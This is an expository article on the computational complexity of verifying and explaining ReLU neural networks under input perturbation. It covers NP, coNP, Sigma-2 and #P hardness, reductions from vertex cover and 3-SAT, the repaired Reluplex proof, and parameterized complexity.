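# The computational complexity of verifying and explaining neural networks under input perturbation

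## What is being asked when a network is verified or explained?

Verifying or explaining a trained network's output on a given input means asking what happens to that output when the input changes. One such question is whether altering a few pixels can turn the label "stop sign" into another label. Another is which entries on a loan application were enough by themselves to cause the refusal. Complexity theory, a branch of theoretical computer science, classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. Most of these questions are hard for the networks in common use. No known method answers them efficiently in every case, and most theorists expect that none exists.

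Verification researchers want to certify that a network behaves properly on a whole set of inputs, such as every slightly altered version of a photograph, while explanation researchers want to know why a network gave a particular output. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal whose software rejects a paper, and an author who demands a reason. The editor could reply that the paper would have been accepted with a better motivation and two fewer formulas. Other possible replies are that any paper with more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points fails, whatever its content, or that the journal accepts only 1 in 20 of the papers that never cite it. All of these replies are about papers the author did not submit. A safety certificate likewise covers inputs that nobody has tried yet, so the two fields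 use much the same mathematics.

### ReLU networks and a small example

A ReLU network consists of layers of units. Each hidden unit multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight, sums the results, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The last step applies the rectified linear unit function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The outputs of hidden layer i are hᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where h₀ is the input x, Wᵢ contains the layer's weights and bᵢ contains its biases.

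A classifier turns the numbers from the last hidden layer into a label. The simplest kind has two labels, 0 and 1. It computes one final weighted sum, the score, and outputs 1 if the score is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. During training, engineers usually pass the score through a smooth function, but Barceló and colleagues point out that a finished classifier's decision depends only on the score, so a simple threshold gives the same labels. In their setting, the inputs are Boolean (each feature is 0 or 1) and the weights and biases are rational numbers, so the size of a network can be defined as the number of digits needed to write down all its weights and biases.

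For any input, each hidden unit is either active (its weighted sum is at least 0) or inactive. Once the pattern of active and inactive units is fixed, each max can be replaced by its weighted sum or by 0, so the score is a linear function of the input. The network is therefore linear on each of many pieces of the input space, with bends where the pieces meet. With r hidden units there can be up to 2^r patterns, and much of the difficulty of verifying and explaining the network comes from this exponential growth.

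Here is a network with three inputs and two hidden units, small enough to check by hand:

N(x) = 1 if ½ − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(1 − x₂ − x₃) ≥ 0, and N(x) = 0 otherwise.

On Boolean inputs, ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) equals 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 0, and 0 otherwise. The unit therefore outputs 1 exactly when "x₁ or x₂" is false. The other unit does the same for "x₂ or x₃". The score is ½ if both conditions are true and negative if either is false, so the network computes (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃).

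| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) | ReLU(1 − x₂ − x₃) | Score | N(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −3/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The output is 1 on five of the eight rows. Every question about this network starts from the input (0,0,0), where the output is 0. The formula also accepts real numbers. At (0.2, 0.1, 0.4), the hidden units output 0.7 and 0.5, the score is −0.7, and the label is again 0.

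Anyone can answer a question about a network with three Boolean features by reading a table of its outputs for all eight inputs. With 100 features, the table would have 2^100 rows (about 10^30), too many to read. The complexity question is whether a faster method can always find the answer without the full table.

### Which changes count

To determine what happens when the input changes, one must first specify which changes to consider. The set of changed inputs is called the perturbation set, and most of the literature uses one of three kinds.

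For real-valued inputs such as pixel brightnesses, the allowed inputs usually form a ball around the original input. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives a typical definition, in which the ball of radius ε around an input x₀ contains every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε. Each feature may therefore move by up to ε, independently of the rest. If the score at x₀ is positive, the network is robust there when the score stays positive throughout the ball. The ball contains infinitely many points, so it is impossible to test them all one at a time.

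For Boolean inputs, the natural choice is to limit how many features can be flipped. The distance between two inputs is the number of features in which they differ, and the perturbation set contains every input within distance k of the original. For example, the set around (0,0,0) with k = 1 contains four inputs, the original and the three with a single 1. These sets are finite but grow quickly. With 100 features, there are about 17 trillion ways to flip exactly ten.

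Explanations often need a different set of inputs, in which some features keep their present values and the others may take any value. Barceló and colleagues call these inputs completions. If x₂ stays at 0 in the example and the other two features are free, there are four completions. With m free Boolean features, there are 2^m.

Robustness to one kind of change does not guarantee robustness to another. A network can withstand a tiny shift in every pixel and still change its label when a single pixel goes from black to white. A guarantee for any of these sets covers only the inputs in that set, and the sets normally leave out inputs such as a photograph taken from another angle.

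### Four forms of question

Once the perturbation set is defined, most questions take one of four logical forms. In the table, x is the original input and y ranges over the perturbed inputs.

| Question | Logical form | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a change that flips the output? | there is a y with N(y) ≠ N(x) | NP |
| Does every change leave the output alone? | for all y, N(y) = N(x) | coNP |
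| Is there a small set of features that fixes the output against every change to the others? | there is a set S such that, for all y that agree with x on S, N(y) = N(x) | Sigma-2 |
| For what share of the changes does the output hold? | how many y have N(y) = N(x)? | #P |

Three of these are yes-or-no questions because the standard complexity classes contain problems of that type. A person who wants an explanation would ask for the smallest change that flips the output, but theorists add a number k and ask whether a flip is possible with at most k changes. This yes-or-no version is called *minimum change required*. Little is lost, since someone who can answer it for any k can find the size of the smallest change by trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the answer is yes.

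The baseline class is P, the set of problems that a program can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. P includes linear programming, the task of finding a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities, and running a network on one input.

NP contains the problems whose yes answers have short proofs. *The Polynomial Hierarchy*, a set of Georgia Tech lecture notes (Ladha and Wechsler, 2024), describes such a proof as a certificate that makes a fast checking program accept. If the question is whether changing the input can flip a network's output, the obvious certificate is the changed input itself. Running the network on it and comparing the labels is fast, even though finding that input may take a very long time.

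This argument has a gap when inputs are real-valued, because a real number can have infinitely many digits and a certificate must be short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found this gap in an earlier, much-cited proof that verification is in NP, and closed it. They study reachability, the general form of the flipping question: is there an input that meets given linear conditions and whose output meets other given linear conditions? Their certificate is the pattern of active and inactive units. Under a given pattern the network is linear, so the remaining problem is a linear program, which an efficient algorithm can solve. By a standard fact about linear programs, if any suitable input exists, one exists that takes only a moderate number of digits to write.

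coNP is the mirror image of NP. Its problems have short proofs for the answer no. "Does every change leave the output alone?" is the typical case, since one changed input with a different label refutes it. This is the form of the verification problem: given a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output, decide whether every input in the set meets the condition. It is also what complete verifiers certify, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes, with Marabou and α,β-CROWN as its examples. (A verifier is complete if it always reaches a definite answer, given enough time.)

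A program that always answers the NP question correctly also answers the coNP question if its yes and no are swapped. The two questions still differ in how easily a yes can be proved. An attack on a network is easy to demonstrate, but what matters for safety is proving that no attack exists, and nobody knows a general way to write a short, quickly checkable proof of that. Most theorists think no such way exists.

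Sigma-2 contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for all responses, some checkable condition holds?" One such question is whether there is a small set of features that fixes the output. Such a set is called a sufficient reason, and the label must stay the same under every allowed change to the remaining features. Even a correctly guessed set is no longer easy to check, because the check is itself a coNP question. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives backdoor detection as another example. A backdoor is a patch of pixels that forces a chosen label on any image containing it, so the question is whether there is a patch such that all images carrying it receive that label.

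The order of "there is" and "for all" matters. "A single perturbation fools the network on every image" is a stronger statement than "every image has some perturbation that fools the network", although both use one of each.

Wurm shows why sorting questions by logical form works so well for ReLU networks. A formula of linear arithmetic can describe the whole network, including the value of every unit, and its length is proportional to the network's size. Any question about the network's inputs then becomes a sentence that begins with some sequence of "there is" and "for all". A theorem that Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 gives a complexity class for each such sequence. The class is only an upper bound, so a question can be easier than its form suggests. For example, Barceló and colleagues can find the smallest sufficient reason in polynomial time for a network without hidden layers. The argument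 also requires fixed weights. If the weights vary too, the formula contains products of unknowns, so it is no longer linear and the problem can fall outside this family of classes.

The answer to the question about shares is a number, so the question belongs to a different kind of class. #P (read "sharp P") contains the problems of counting how many certificates an NP question has. For Boolean features, the number of completions with output 1, divided by the number of all completions, is the probability of output 1 when each free feature is set by a fair coin toss. An exact count of the changes that flip the output also answers the simpler questions of whether some change flips it and whether every change leaves it alone, since it is enough to check whether the count is zero. Seinosuke Toda proved the much stronger result that a machine with instant answers to counting problems could solve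 in polynomial time every problem in NP, coNP, Sigma-2 and the classes built by adding further layers of "there is" and "for all".

### 3-SAT and the art of translation

Membership in NP does not make a problem hard, since every yes-or-no problem in P is in NP too. To argue that a problem is hard, theorists compare it with one that has resisted everybody, and the usual choice is 3-SAT. An instance is a formula made of three-part "or" clauses joined by "and", such as this one from Sälzer and Lange:

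(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

The question is whether the variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Here they can, for example with X₁ and X₂ both true. With n variables there are 2^n possible assignments, and the obvious method tries them all.

In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed that every problem in NP can be efficiently translated into the problem of whether a logical formula is satisfiable. Formulas with three-part clauses suffice, and this restricted problem is called 3-SAT. Such a translation, called a reduction, turns each instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer, so a fast program for B would yield a fast one for A. To show that a question about networks is hard, one has to translate 3-SAT into it, because translating the question into 3-SAT would show only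 that it is no harder than 3-SAT.

Such a translation can follow the example network, with one hidden unit per clause. The unit for (X₀ or X₁ or X₂) is ReLU(1 − x₀ − x₁ − x₂), which is 1 if all three variables are 0, and 0 otherwise. Where a variable appears with a "not", 1 − x replaces x, so the second clause above becomes ReLU(x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − 1). The network subtracts all the units from ½ and applies the threshold. On Boolean inputs, it outputs 1 exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula, so a fast program for deciding whether such a network ever outputs 1 on Boolean inputs would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Real-valued inputs need extra units, because a value like 0.4 is neither true nor false. Wurm's construction handles them with 4n + 2m + 1 units beyond the inputs, for n variables and m clauses, so the network is only moderately larger than the formula.

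(The three-input example has clauses with two parts. Satisfiability for such formulas is in P, even for very long ones, so the example is useful for seeing what the questions mean and useless as evidence that they are hard.)

A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Complete problems are the hardest in their class. NP has tens of thousands of them, and a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all of them. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another.

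For ReLU networks on Boolean features, Barceló and colleagues proved that all four forms of question are as hard as questions of their form can be: flipping the output within a budget of feature changes is NP-complete, checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete, finding a sufficient reason of at most k features is Sigma-2-complete, and counting completions is #P-complete. Theorists widely believe that NP is harder than P, Sigma-2 harder than NP, and #P harder still.

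### What a worst-case result rules out

These hardness results are conditional. If P ≠ NP, then no polynomial-time program answers an NP-hard question correctly on every instance. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, and Computational Complexity still listed the problem as open in December 2026. Fortnow believes that they differ but does not expect to see a proof.

The theorem rules out a fast program that is correct on every instance, so each fast program must give a wrong answer, or none, for some networks and inputs. There must be infinitely many such failures, since a programmer could patch finitely many with a list. But the theorem does not identify those networks or establish whether they resemble trained ones. The networks in the proofs encode logical formulas. Fortnow remarks that even if P ≠ NP, existing software may cope well with the instances that matter to people, and that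 P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anybody to use.

Wurm's hardness result for backdoors concerns the worst case, so many backdoors may still be easy to find. Wurm contrasts it with a stronger kind of hardness shown by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, who showed how to plant a backdoor that no efficient detector can find, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their result rules out efficient detection for the networks someone has actually tampered with in this way, but neither theorem implies the other.

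A complexity class also does not fix a running time for any particular network. The classes describe growth over infinitely many instances of increasing size, so a single network, such as the one with three inputs, does not have a complexity class. P ≠ NP would not imply that 3-SAT takes exponential time. That was a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, which algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new running time as 2^O(n log log n / √log n), which grows slightly more slowly than exponentially but is still very far from polynomial.

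That speed-up shows how little an asymptotic statement can mean at practical input sizes. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of one such family don't start to beat the best older method on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. Lower bounds deserve the same caution, because an NP-hard problem can still take only a second to solve at the size somebody needs, or be fast to solve whenever one part of the instance, such as the number of features, stays small.

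Finally, the hardness results apply only to algorithms that must answer the exact question for every network. They do not cover verifiers that may return "unknown" or that accept only networks with a special structure. Approximating the answer is a different problem, and whether it is any easier must be proved separately.

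## Why is it hard to tell whether a small change can flip the output?

In the simplest version of this question, called minimum change required, the features are Boolean and at most k of them can be flipped. The problem is in NP because the changed input is a certificate, and Barceló and colleagues showed that it is NP-hard by reducing a graph problem to it. The proof below slightly simplifies theirs.

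### One hidden unit per edge

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. A vertex cover is a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every edge. If the edges are corridors and the nodes are junctions, guards at the nodes of a vertex cover can watch every corridor. Deciding whether a graph has a vertex cover of at most k nodes is NP-complete.

The network built from a graph has one Boolean input x_v for each node v, where x_v = 1 means that v is in the chosen set. For each edge between nodes u and v, it has a hidden unit ReLU(1 − x_u − x_v), which outputs 1 if neither u nor v is in the set and 0 otherwise. The score is ½ minus the sum of the hidden units, so the label is 1 exactly when every edge has at least one end in the set.

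The perturbation starts from the all-zero input, which represents the empty set. If the graph has m ≥ 1 edges, all m units output 1, so the score is ½ − m and the label is 0. Flipping a feature to 1 adds a node to the set.

If the graph has a vertex cover of at most k nodes, flipping the features of those nodes brings every hidden unit to 0, which raises the score to ½ and changes the label. Conversely, suppose that flipping at most k features changes the label. Then the score is at least 0, so the hidden units add up to at most ½. Each unit outputs a whole number on Boolean inputs, so they must all output 0, which means that the flipped nodes touch every edge. Therefore, at most k flips can change the label exactly when the graph has a vertex cover of at most k nodes. The network has one input per node and one hidden unit per edge, so it is quick to construct. A fast algorithm for minimum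 change required would therefore give a fast algorithm for vertex cover and for every other problem in NP.

The three-input example network comes from translating a path with edges 1–2 and 2–3. Node 2 touches both edges, so flipping x₂ alone raises the score from −3/2 to ½, which is enough to flip the output. Flipping x₁ alone leaves edge 2–3 uncovered, so the score only rises to −½. Adding an edge between nodes 1 and 3 makes the graph a triangle and adds the unit ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₃) to the network. No single node touches all three edges, so the smallest change that flips the output then involves two inputs.

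Barceló and colleagues prove the same result with a longer argument. They write the graph as a logical formula, with "x_u or x_v" for each edge, then apply a general lemma that ReLU networks can simulate any Boolean circuit. In the lemma, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not" and ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) computes "and". They need the lemma anyway for their other hardness proofs, but a single hidden layer is enough for vertex cover.

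### Why linear classifiers and decision trees are easy

A linear classifier has no hidden units, only one weighted sum and a threshold. Suppose its current label is 1, meaning its score is at least 0. Flipping feature i lowers the score by a fixed amount, which Barceló and colleagues call the feature's importance: wᵢ if xᵢ is 1, and −wᵢ if xᵢ is 0. Sorting the features by importance and flipping the top k, leaving out any whose importance is not positive, lowers the score as much as possible with at most k flips. If the score is still at least 0, no set of k or fewer flips can change the label.

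With weights (3, −5, −2), a bias of 6 and the input (1, 0, 1), the score is 7 and the importances are 3, 5 and −2. Flipping the second feature lowers the score to 2, and flipping the first as well lowers it to −1, so changing the output takes at least two flips.

Sorting works because the effect of one flip does not depend on the others, which is no longer true with hidden units. Consider a graph in which a hub has edges to three nodes a, b and c, and each of these has an edge to its own outer node. In the corresponding network, starting from the all-zero input, flipping the hub raises the score by 3, flipping a, b or c raises it by 2, and flipping an outer node raises it by 1. If three flips are allowed, sorting by these numbers selects the hub and two of its neighbours, which leaves one outer edge uncovered, whereas flipping a, b and c covers every edge.

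Decision trees are easy for another reason. At each internal node of a decision tree, the value of one feature determines which branch to follow, and each leaf carries a label. Barceló and colleagues work up from the leaves, computing for each node the least number of flips needed to get from there to a leaf with the other label. This number is 0 for a leaf with the other label and infinity for a leaf with the present label. For an internal node, it is either the number for the child that the feature's present value leads to or 1 plus the number for the other child, whichever is smaller. The number for the root is the least number of flips that changes the tree's output.

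A small decision tree computes the example network's function. It tests x₂ first and outputs 1 if x₂ = 1. Otherwise it tests x₁ and outputs 0 if x₁ = 0. If x₁ = 1, it tests x₃ and outputs its value. At the input (0,0,0), reaching an output of 1 takes at least 1 flip from the x₃ node and 2 from the x₁ node. The root gets the smaller of 2 (keeping x₂ = 0) and 1 (flipping x₂), so the answer is 1, as before. The method visits each node once, so it takes time linear in the size of the tree. It requires that no path test the same feature twice, because otherwise it could count a flip that contradicts an earlier test on the same path.

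Checking whether a small change can flip the output is easy for decision trees and hard for neural networks, even when the two compute the same function. This is because complexity theory measures running time relative to the length of the description, and a function's tree can be much longer than its network. The vertex-cover network for a graph of 50 separate edges has 50 hidden units, but any decision tree for the same function has more than 600 million leaves. If a program could turn every vertex-cover network into a decision tree in polynomial time, then P would equal NP.

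### Real-valued inputs

The argument so far applies only to Boolean inputs, but pixel brightnesses and sensor readings are not Boolean. We can't use the vertex-cover networks to show that checking robustness in a ball of real-valued inputs is also hard. If each input can take any value from 0 to 1, and we measure a change by the total amount the inputs move, then finding the smallest change that flips these networks' output is easy.

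Each hidden unit is a convex function of the inputs (its graph only ever bends upwards), and the score subtracts all of them. The inputs with label 1 therefore form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between two of them never leaves it. A linear program can find the point of this region nearest to the origin. For each edge, the program replaces the ReLU with a variable t that must be at least 0 and at least 1 − x_u − x_v. The t's must add up to at most ½, and the program minimises the sum of the x's.

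For the path, the smallest total change is to raise x₂ to ¾. For the triangle, it is to raise all three inputs to 5/12, for a total of 5/4, whereas the Boolean version required flipping two inputs. A vertex cover can't include 5/12 of a node, so the linear program solves the continuous problem without solving the graph problem. If each input can instead move independently by up to ε, a similar linear program shows that the path network keeps its label at the origin for every ε below 3/8.

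Whether allowing real-valued inputs makes the problem easier depends on how distance is measured. It does not if the limit is on the number of features that may change. Raising an input never lowers the score of a vertex-cover network, so an attacker who may change k features can do no better than raise them all to 1, and the problem is still vertex cover.

For the usual perturbation balls, a hardness proof needs a part of the network that keeps intermediate feature values from helping to flip the output. ReLU units with positive weights in the score can do this. For example, ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) is the distance of x from ½, so on the interval from 0 to 1 it is greatest at the two ends. If the score contains such a term for every feature, its high values tend to lie at the corners of the box, and a box with n features has 2ⁿ corners.

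### The reduction from 3-SAT and its repair

In *Reluplex*, which introduced a verifier of that name, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove that verification is NP-complete. They study reachability, the problem of deciding whether any input that satisfies a set of linear conditions produces an output that satisfies another set. To encode a 3-SAT formula, they build the network from four kinds of small sub-networks called gadgets.

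| Gadget | Formula | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Not | 1 − x | swaps 0 and 1 |
| Or | 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) | 1 if any of the three parts is 1, otherwise 0 |
| And | y₁ + … + y_m | equals m only if all m clauses output 1 |
| Boolean-forcing | ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) | lies between 0 and ε only if x is close to 0 or 1 |

Each clause gets an "or" gadget, with "not" gadgets in front where needed, and the "and" gadget adds up the clauses. The "or" gadget needs its ReLU because a plain sum would give 3 for a clause with three true parts, and the surplus could make up for false clauses. With the ReLU, a true clause adds exactly 1 however many of its parts are true. So if the inputs are 0 or 1, the final sum equals m only when the assignment satisfies the formula.

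The constraints so far still allow inputs between 0 and 1. Linear inequalities alone cannot rule these values out, because any list of them that allows both 0 and 1 also allows ½. The Boolean-forcing gadget was meant to exclude these values but fails to do so. Sälzer and Lange (2021) pointed out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that at x = 2ε, for small ε, the gadget outputs 0, which is inside the permitted range. In fact, for any ε up to ½, every x from 0 to 1 gives an output in that range.

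If every input is ½, every variable and every negated variable also has the value ½, so the three parts of each clause add up to 3/2 and each "or" gadget outputs exactly 1. This meets all the conditions, so the translation as published gives the answer yes for every formula, including those that no assignment satisfies. It therefore does not show anything about hardness.

Sälzer and Lange repair the proof by replacing the faulty gadget with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ and requiring it to equal 0. This is again the distance from ½, but shifted down by ½ so that it equals 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1 (at 0.4 it is −0.4). Every admissible input must now be exactly 0 or 1, and the rest of the construction works as intended. Katz and colleagues also fixed the gadget, slightly differently, in a later extended version of their paper.

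Some of these gadgets output a weighted sum without applying a ReLU. A pure ReLU network can compute the same sum by replacing each unit that lacks a ReLU with two ReLU units, because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) uses this substitution to derive the hardness theorem for ReLU layers.

The other half of the proof must show that the problem belongs to NP, and this is where Katz and colleagues left the gap about the number of digits in the guessed input. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which units are active, which turns each ReLU into linear conditions. For a unit with weighted sum z and output h, the conditions are z ≥ 0 and h = z if the unit is guessed to be active, and z ≤ 0 and h = 0 if it is guessed to be inactive.

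In the path network, for example, guessing that both units are active turns the score into x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 3/2. The linear program then searches for inputs that make this score at least 0 and keep both weighted sums non-negative, such as (0, ¾, 0). Sälzer and Lange also use this argument to derive the missing bound on the digits, so the offending input was a valid certificate after all.

The repaired proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Verifying a network without ReLUs requires solving one linear program, so the problem is in P. With r ReLUs, trying all the guesses requires solving at most 2^r linear programs.

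### One hidden layer is enough

Sälzer and Lange went on to strip the construction down to a single hidden layer and a single output. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the network computes

F(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ),

where sⱼ is the sum of the three parts of clause j, with 1 − x in place of x for a negated variable. On inputs between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is never negative, and at a Boolean input it is 0 only if every clause is true. So F can reach n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The network has 2n + m hidden units, which makes 11 for a formula with four variables and three clauses.

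This is already the usual robustness question, because the box of inputs between 0 and 1 is the ball of radius ½ around the point (½, …, ½), where F equals 0. If the label is 1 when F ≥ n/2 and 0 otherwise, the centre has label 0, and the label is constant on the ball exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. Local robustness around one input is therefore coNP-hard even for shallow networks with two labels. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) proves that it is coNP-complete when each feature may move by up to ε. The problem is also coNP-hard for Euclidean balls, but the same argument does not show that it is in coNP, because linear inequalities cannot describe a round ball.

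Sälzer and Lange also prove that, for any positive rational numbers c and d, the problem stays NP-hard even if all the network's weights and biases equal −c, 0 or d. The hardness therefore doesn't depend on the special numbers in F, such as ½ and −1, which a trained network is unlikely to contain in just this arrangement. Their construction uses an eight-layer network in which the value 1/c stands for true and −d/c² for false.

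A sharper form of the objection is that hardness might depend on a network's exact weights, so that changing them slightly would make the network easy to verify. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) tests this with a proof based on a one-hidden-layer network that has four ReLUs for each clause of a Boolean formula. At a Boolean input, each true clause adds ⅓ to the output and each false clause adds 0. Rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so the maximum over the whole box is (m − u)/3, where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number that an assignment can leave false.

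Soltanalian then adds independent random noise, with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), to every weight and bias. The construction starts from formulas that are either fully satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment, two cases that are NP-hard to tell apart. In either case the maximum output is at least m/60 away from the threshold. The total effect of the noise is also proportional to m, but with a smaller constant, so the correct answer changes with probability at most e^(−m/8). So no exact verifier can run in polynomial expected time on the noisy versions of all networks unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. The starting networks are still worst-case, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

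### Very small balls

*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) shows that making the ball much smaller does not alone make the problem easier, even though the constructions from 3-SAT use the corners of the box to represent assignments. The proof starts from a graph whose edges have positive or negative whole-number weights. It is NP-complete to decide whether the nodes can be divided into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The corresponding network has one hidden layer, with two ReLUs per edge, and computes the sum of w_ij · |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges.

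If the inputs are 1 for one group of nodes and 0 for the other, the output is the total weight of the edges between the groups. Fractional inputs can make the output positive only if some input of 0s and 1s does too. Any level between the lowest and highest input divides the nodes into those with inputs above it and the rest, and the edge between i and j connects the two groups over a range of levels of length |xᵢ − xⱼ|. The output at x is therefore the total weight between the groups, integrated over all levels, and it can be positive only if some level gives a division with positive weight.

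Halving all the inputs halves the output. So if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive arbitrarily close to the origin, and suitable biases can move the origin to any other point. Verifying that one output stays below a threshold is therefore coNP-hard for every set of inputs that contains a ball, however small. Froese and colleagues describe the case of one hidden layer and one output as open before their work, but Sälzer and Lange's function F had already covered it for the box. The newer result extends this to every set that contains a ball. Its proof still needs more inputs as the graph grows, but *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for deep networks with a single input.

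For small balls, the theorem proves hardness only around inputs whose score is exactly on the decision threshold. If an input's score is well clear of the threshold, the network is always robust in a small enough ball around that input, and a crude bound on how steeply the score can change is enough to prove it.

### Finding a counterexample and proving that none exists

A slightly changed input that flips the output proves that the network is not robust, whether it came from a careful search, a lucky guess or a buggy program. A search that finds no such input leaves the question open, because it may have missed one.

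Some robust networks have short proofs of robustness. If a graph has k + 1 edges that share no nodes, then k nodes cannot cover it, and a list of those edges proves that k flips will not change the corresponding network's label. But not every robust network has a proof of this kind. Covering a triangle takes two nodes, so the corresponding network is robust to one flip, but any two edges of a triangle share a node.

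For the path network on real-valued inputs, a short proof shows that the score stays negative if no input exceeds ε and ε is below 3/8. ReLU(z) is never less than z, so the score is at most ½ − (1 − x₁ − x₂) − (1 − x₂ − x₃) = x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 3/2, which is at most 4ε − 3/2. F has no such obvious shortcut, because its first sum curves in the opposite direction and the same kind of bound doesn't work. The direct approach is to treat xᵢ below ½ and xᵢ above ½ as separate cases, which can mean 2ⁿ combinations for n variables.

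Some verifiers record this kind of case analysis, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the record as a tree. Each internal node splits a case in two, for instance according to whether a certain ReLU is active or inactive, and each leaf holds a list of numbers proving that the linear constraints of its case contradict one another. Such records are useful because rounding errors can lead a verifier to report that no counterexample exists when one does. Checking the tree is much simpler than building it, because the checker mostly goes through the branches and adds up multiples of the constraints, as *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains. But the tree grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of units, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025).

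A better format might shorten many of these proofs, but *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* points out that a format that always gave short ones would prove that NP = coNP, which is an open problem. Since verification is coNP-complete, short proofs of robustness would yield short proofs that a formula has no satisfying assignment, or that a graph has no vertex cover of k nodes. Assuming that no such format exists is stronger than assuming that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, then NP = coNP, but nobody has shown the converse, so even a proof that P ≠ NP would leave open whether every robust network has a short proof of robustness.

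## Is the problem easier for shallow networks or few inputs?

The hardness proofs for verification use networks that grow with the formula or graph they encode. NP-hardness does not rule out fast methods for networks that are small in some respect, as many real ones are. A controller may read only five sensors, for example, and a simple classifier may have a single hidden layer. For ReLU networks, verification is easy when there are few hidden units. Having few inputs helps much less, and a narrow network can be as hard to verify as a wide one if it is deep enough.

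### When one small number is enough

Parameterized complexity measures running time in terms of both the length of the problem's description and a chosen parameter k. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, illustrates this with the graph problems vertex cover and clique.

An algorithm can search for a vertex cover of at most k nodes by repeatedly picking an uncovered edge and trying each of its two ends, since at least one must be in the cover. Each choice uses up one of the k nodes, so there are at most 2^k branches. In a graph with 1,000 nodes and k = 10, that is at most 1,024 branches.

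A clique is a set of nodes that all have edges to one another. No similar rule narrows the search for a clique of k nodes, and the obvious method is to try every set of k nodes. For a graph with 1,000 nodes and k = 10, that is about 2.6 × 10^23 sets.

Both methods take polynomial time for any fixed k, but the first takes about 2^k times a fixed power of n, and the second takes about n^k. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) · N^c, where N is the length of the description, c is a constant and f is any computable function. Vertex cover is FPT, and theorists believe that clique is not.

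The class W[1] contains the problems that reduce to clique by a translation that keeps the new parameter below some function of the old one. A problem is W[1]-hard if clique reduces to it in the same way. The belief that clique is not fixed-parameter tractable is therefore written FPT ≠ W[1]. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, because clique could be fixed-parameter tractable even if P and NP differ.

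The classes W[2], W[3] and so on are above W[1]. These classes are based on the problem of deciding whether a Boolean circuit outputs 1 for some input with exactly k ones. The level limits how many gates with three or more inputs can be on any path through the circuit. Theorists expect each level to be harder than the one below.

Minimum change required remains hard even when the number of allowed flips, k, is small. The vertex-cover networks don't show this, because vertex cover is easy for small k, but a similar construction based on dominating sets does. A dominating set is a set of nodes such that every node is in the set or has a neighbour in it, and finding one with at most k nodes is W[2]-hard. The new network has one hidden unit per node instead of one per edge. The unit for node v computes ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of the inputs for v and its neighbours, so it outputs 0 only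 if v or a neighbour is in the chosen set. As before, at most k flips can change the label of the all-zero input exactly when the graph has a dominating set of at most k nodes. So even with one hidden layer, we should not expect to do fundamentally better than trying all choices of k features.

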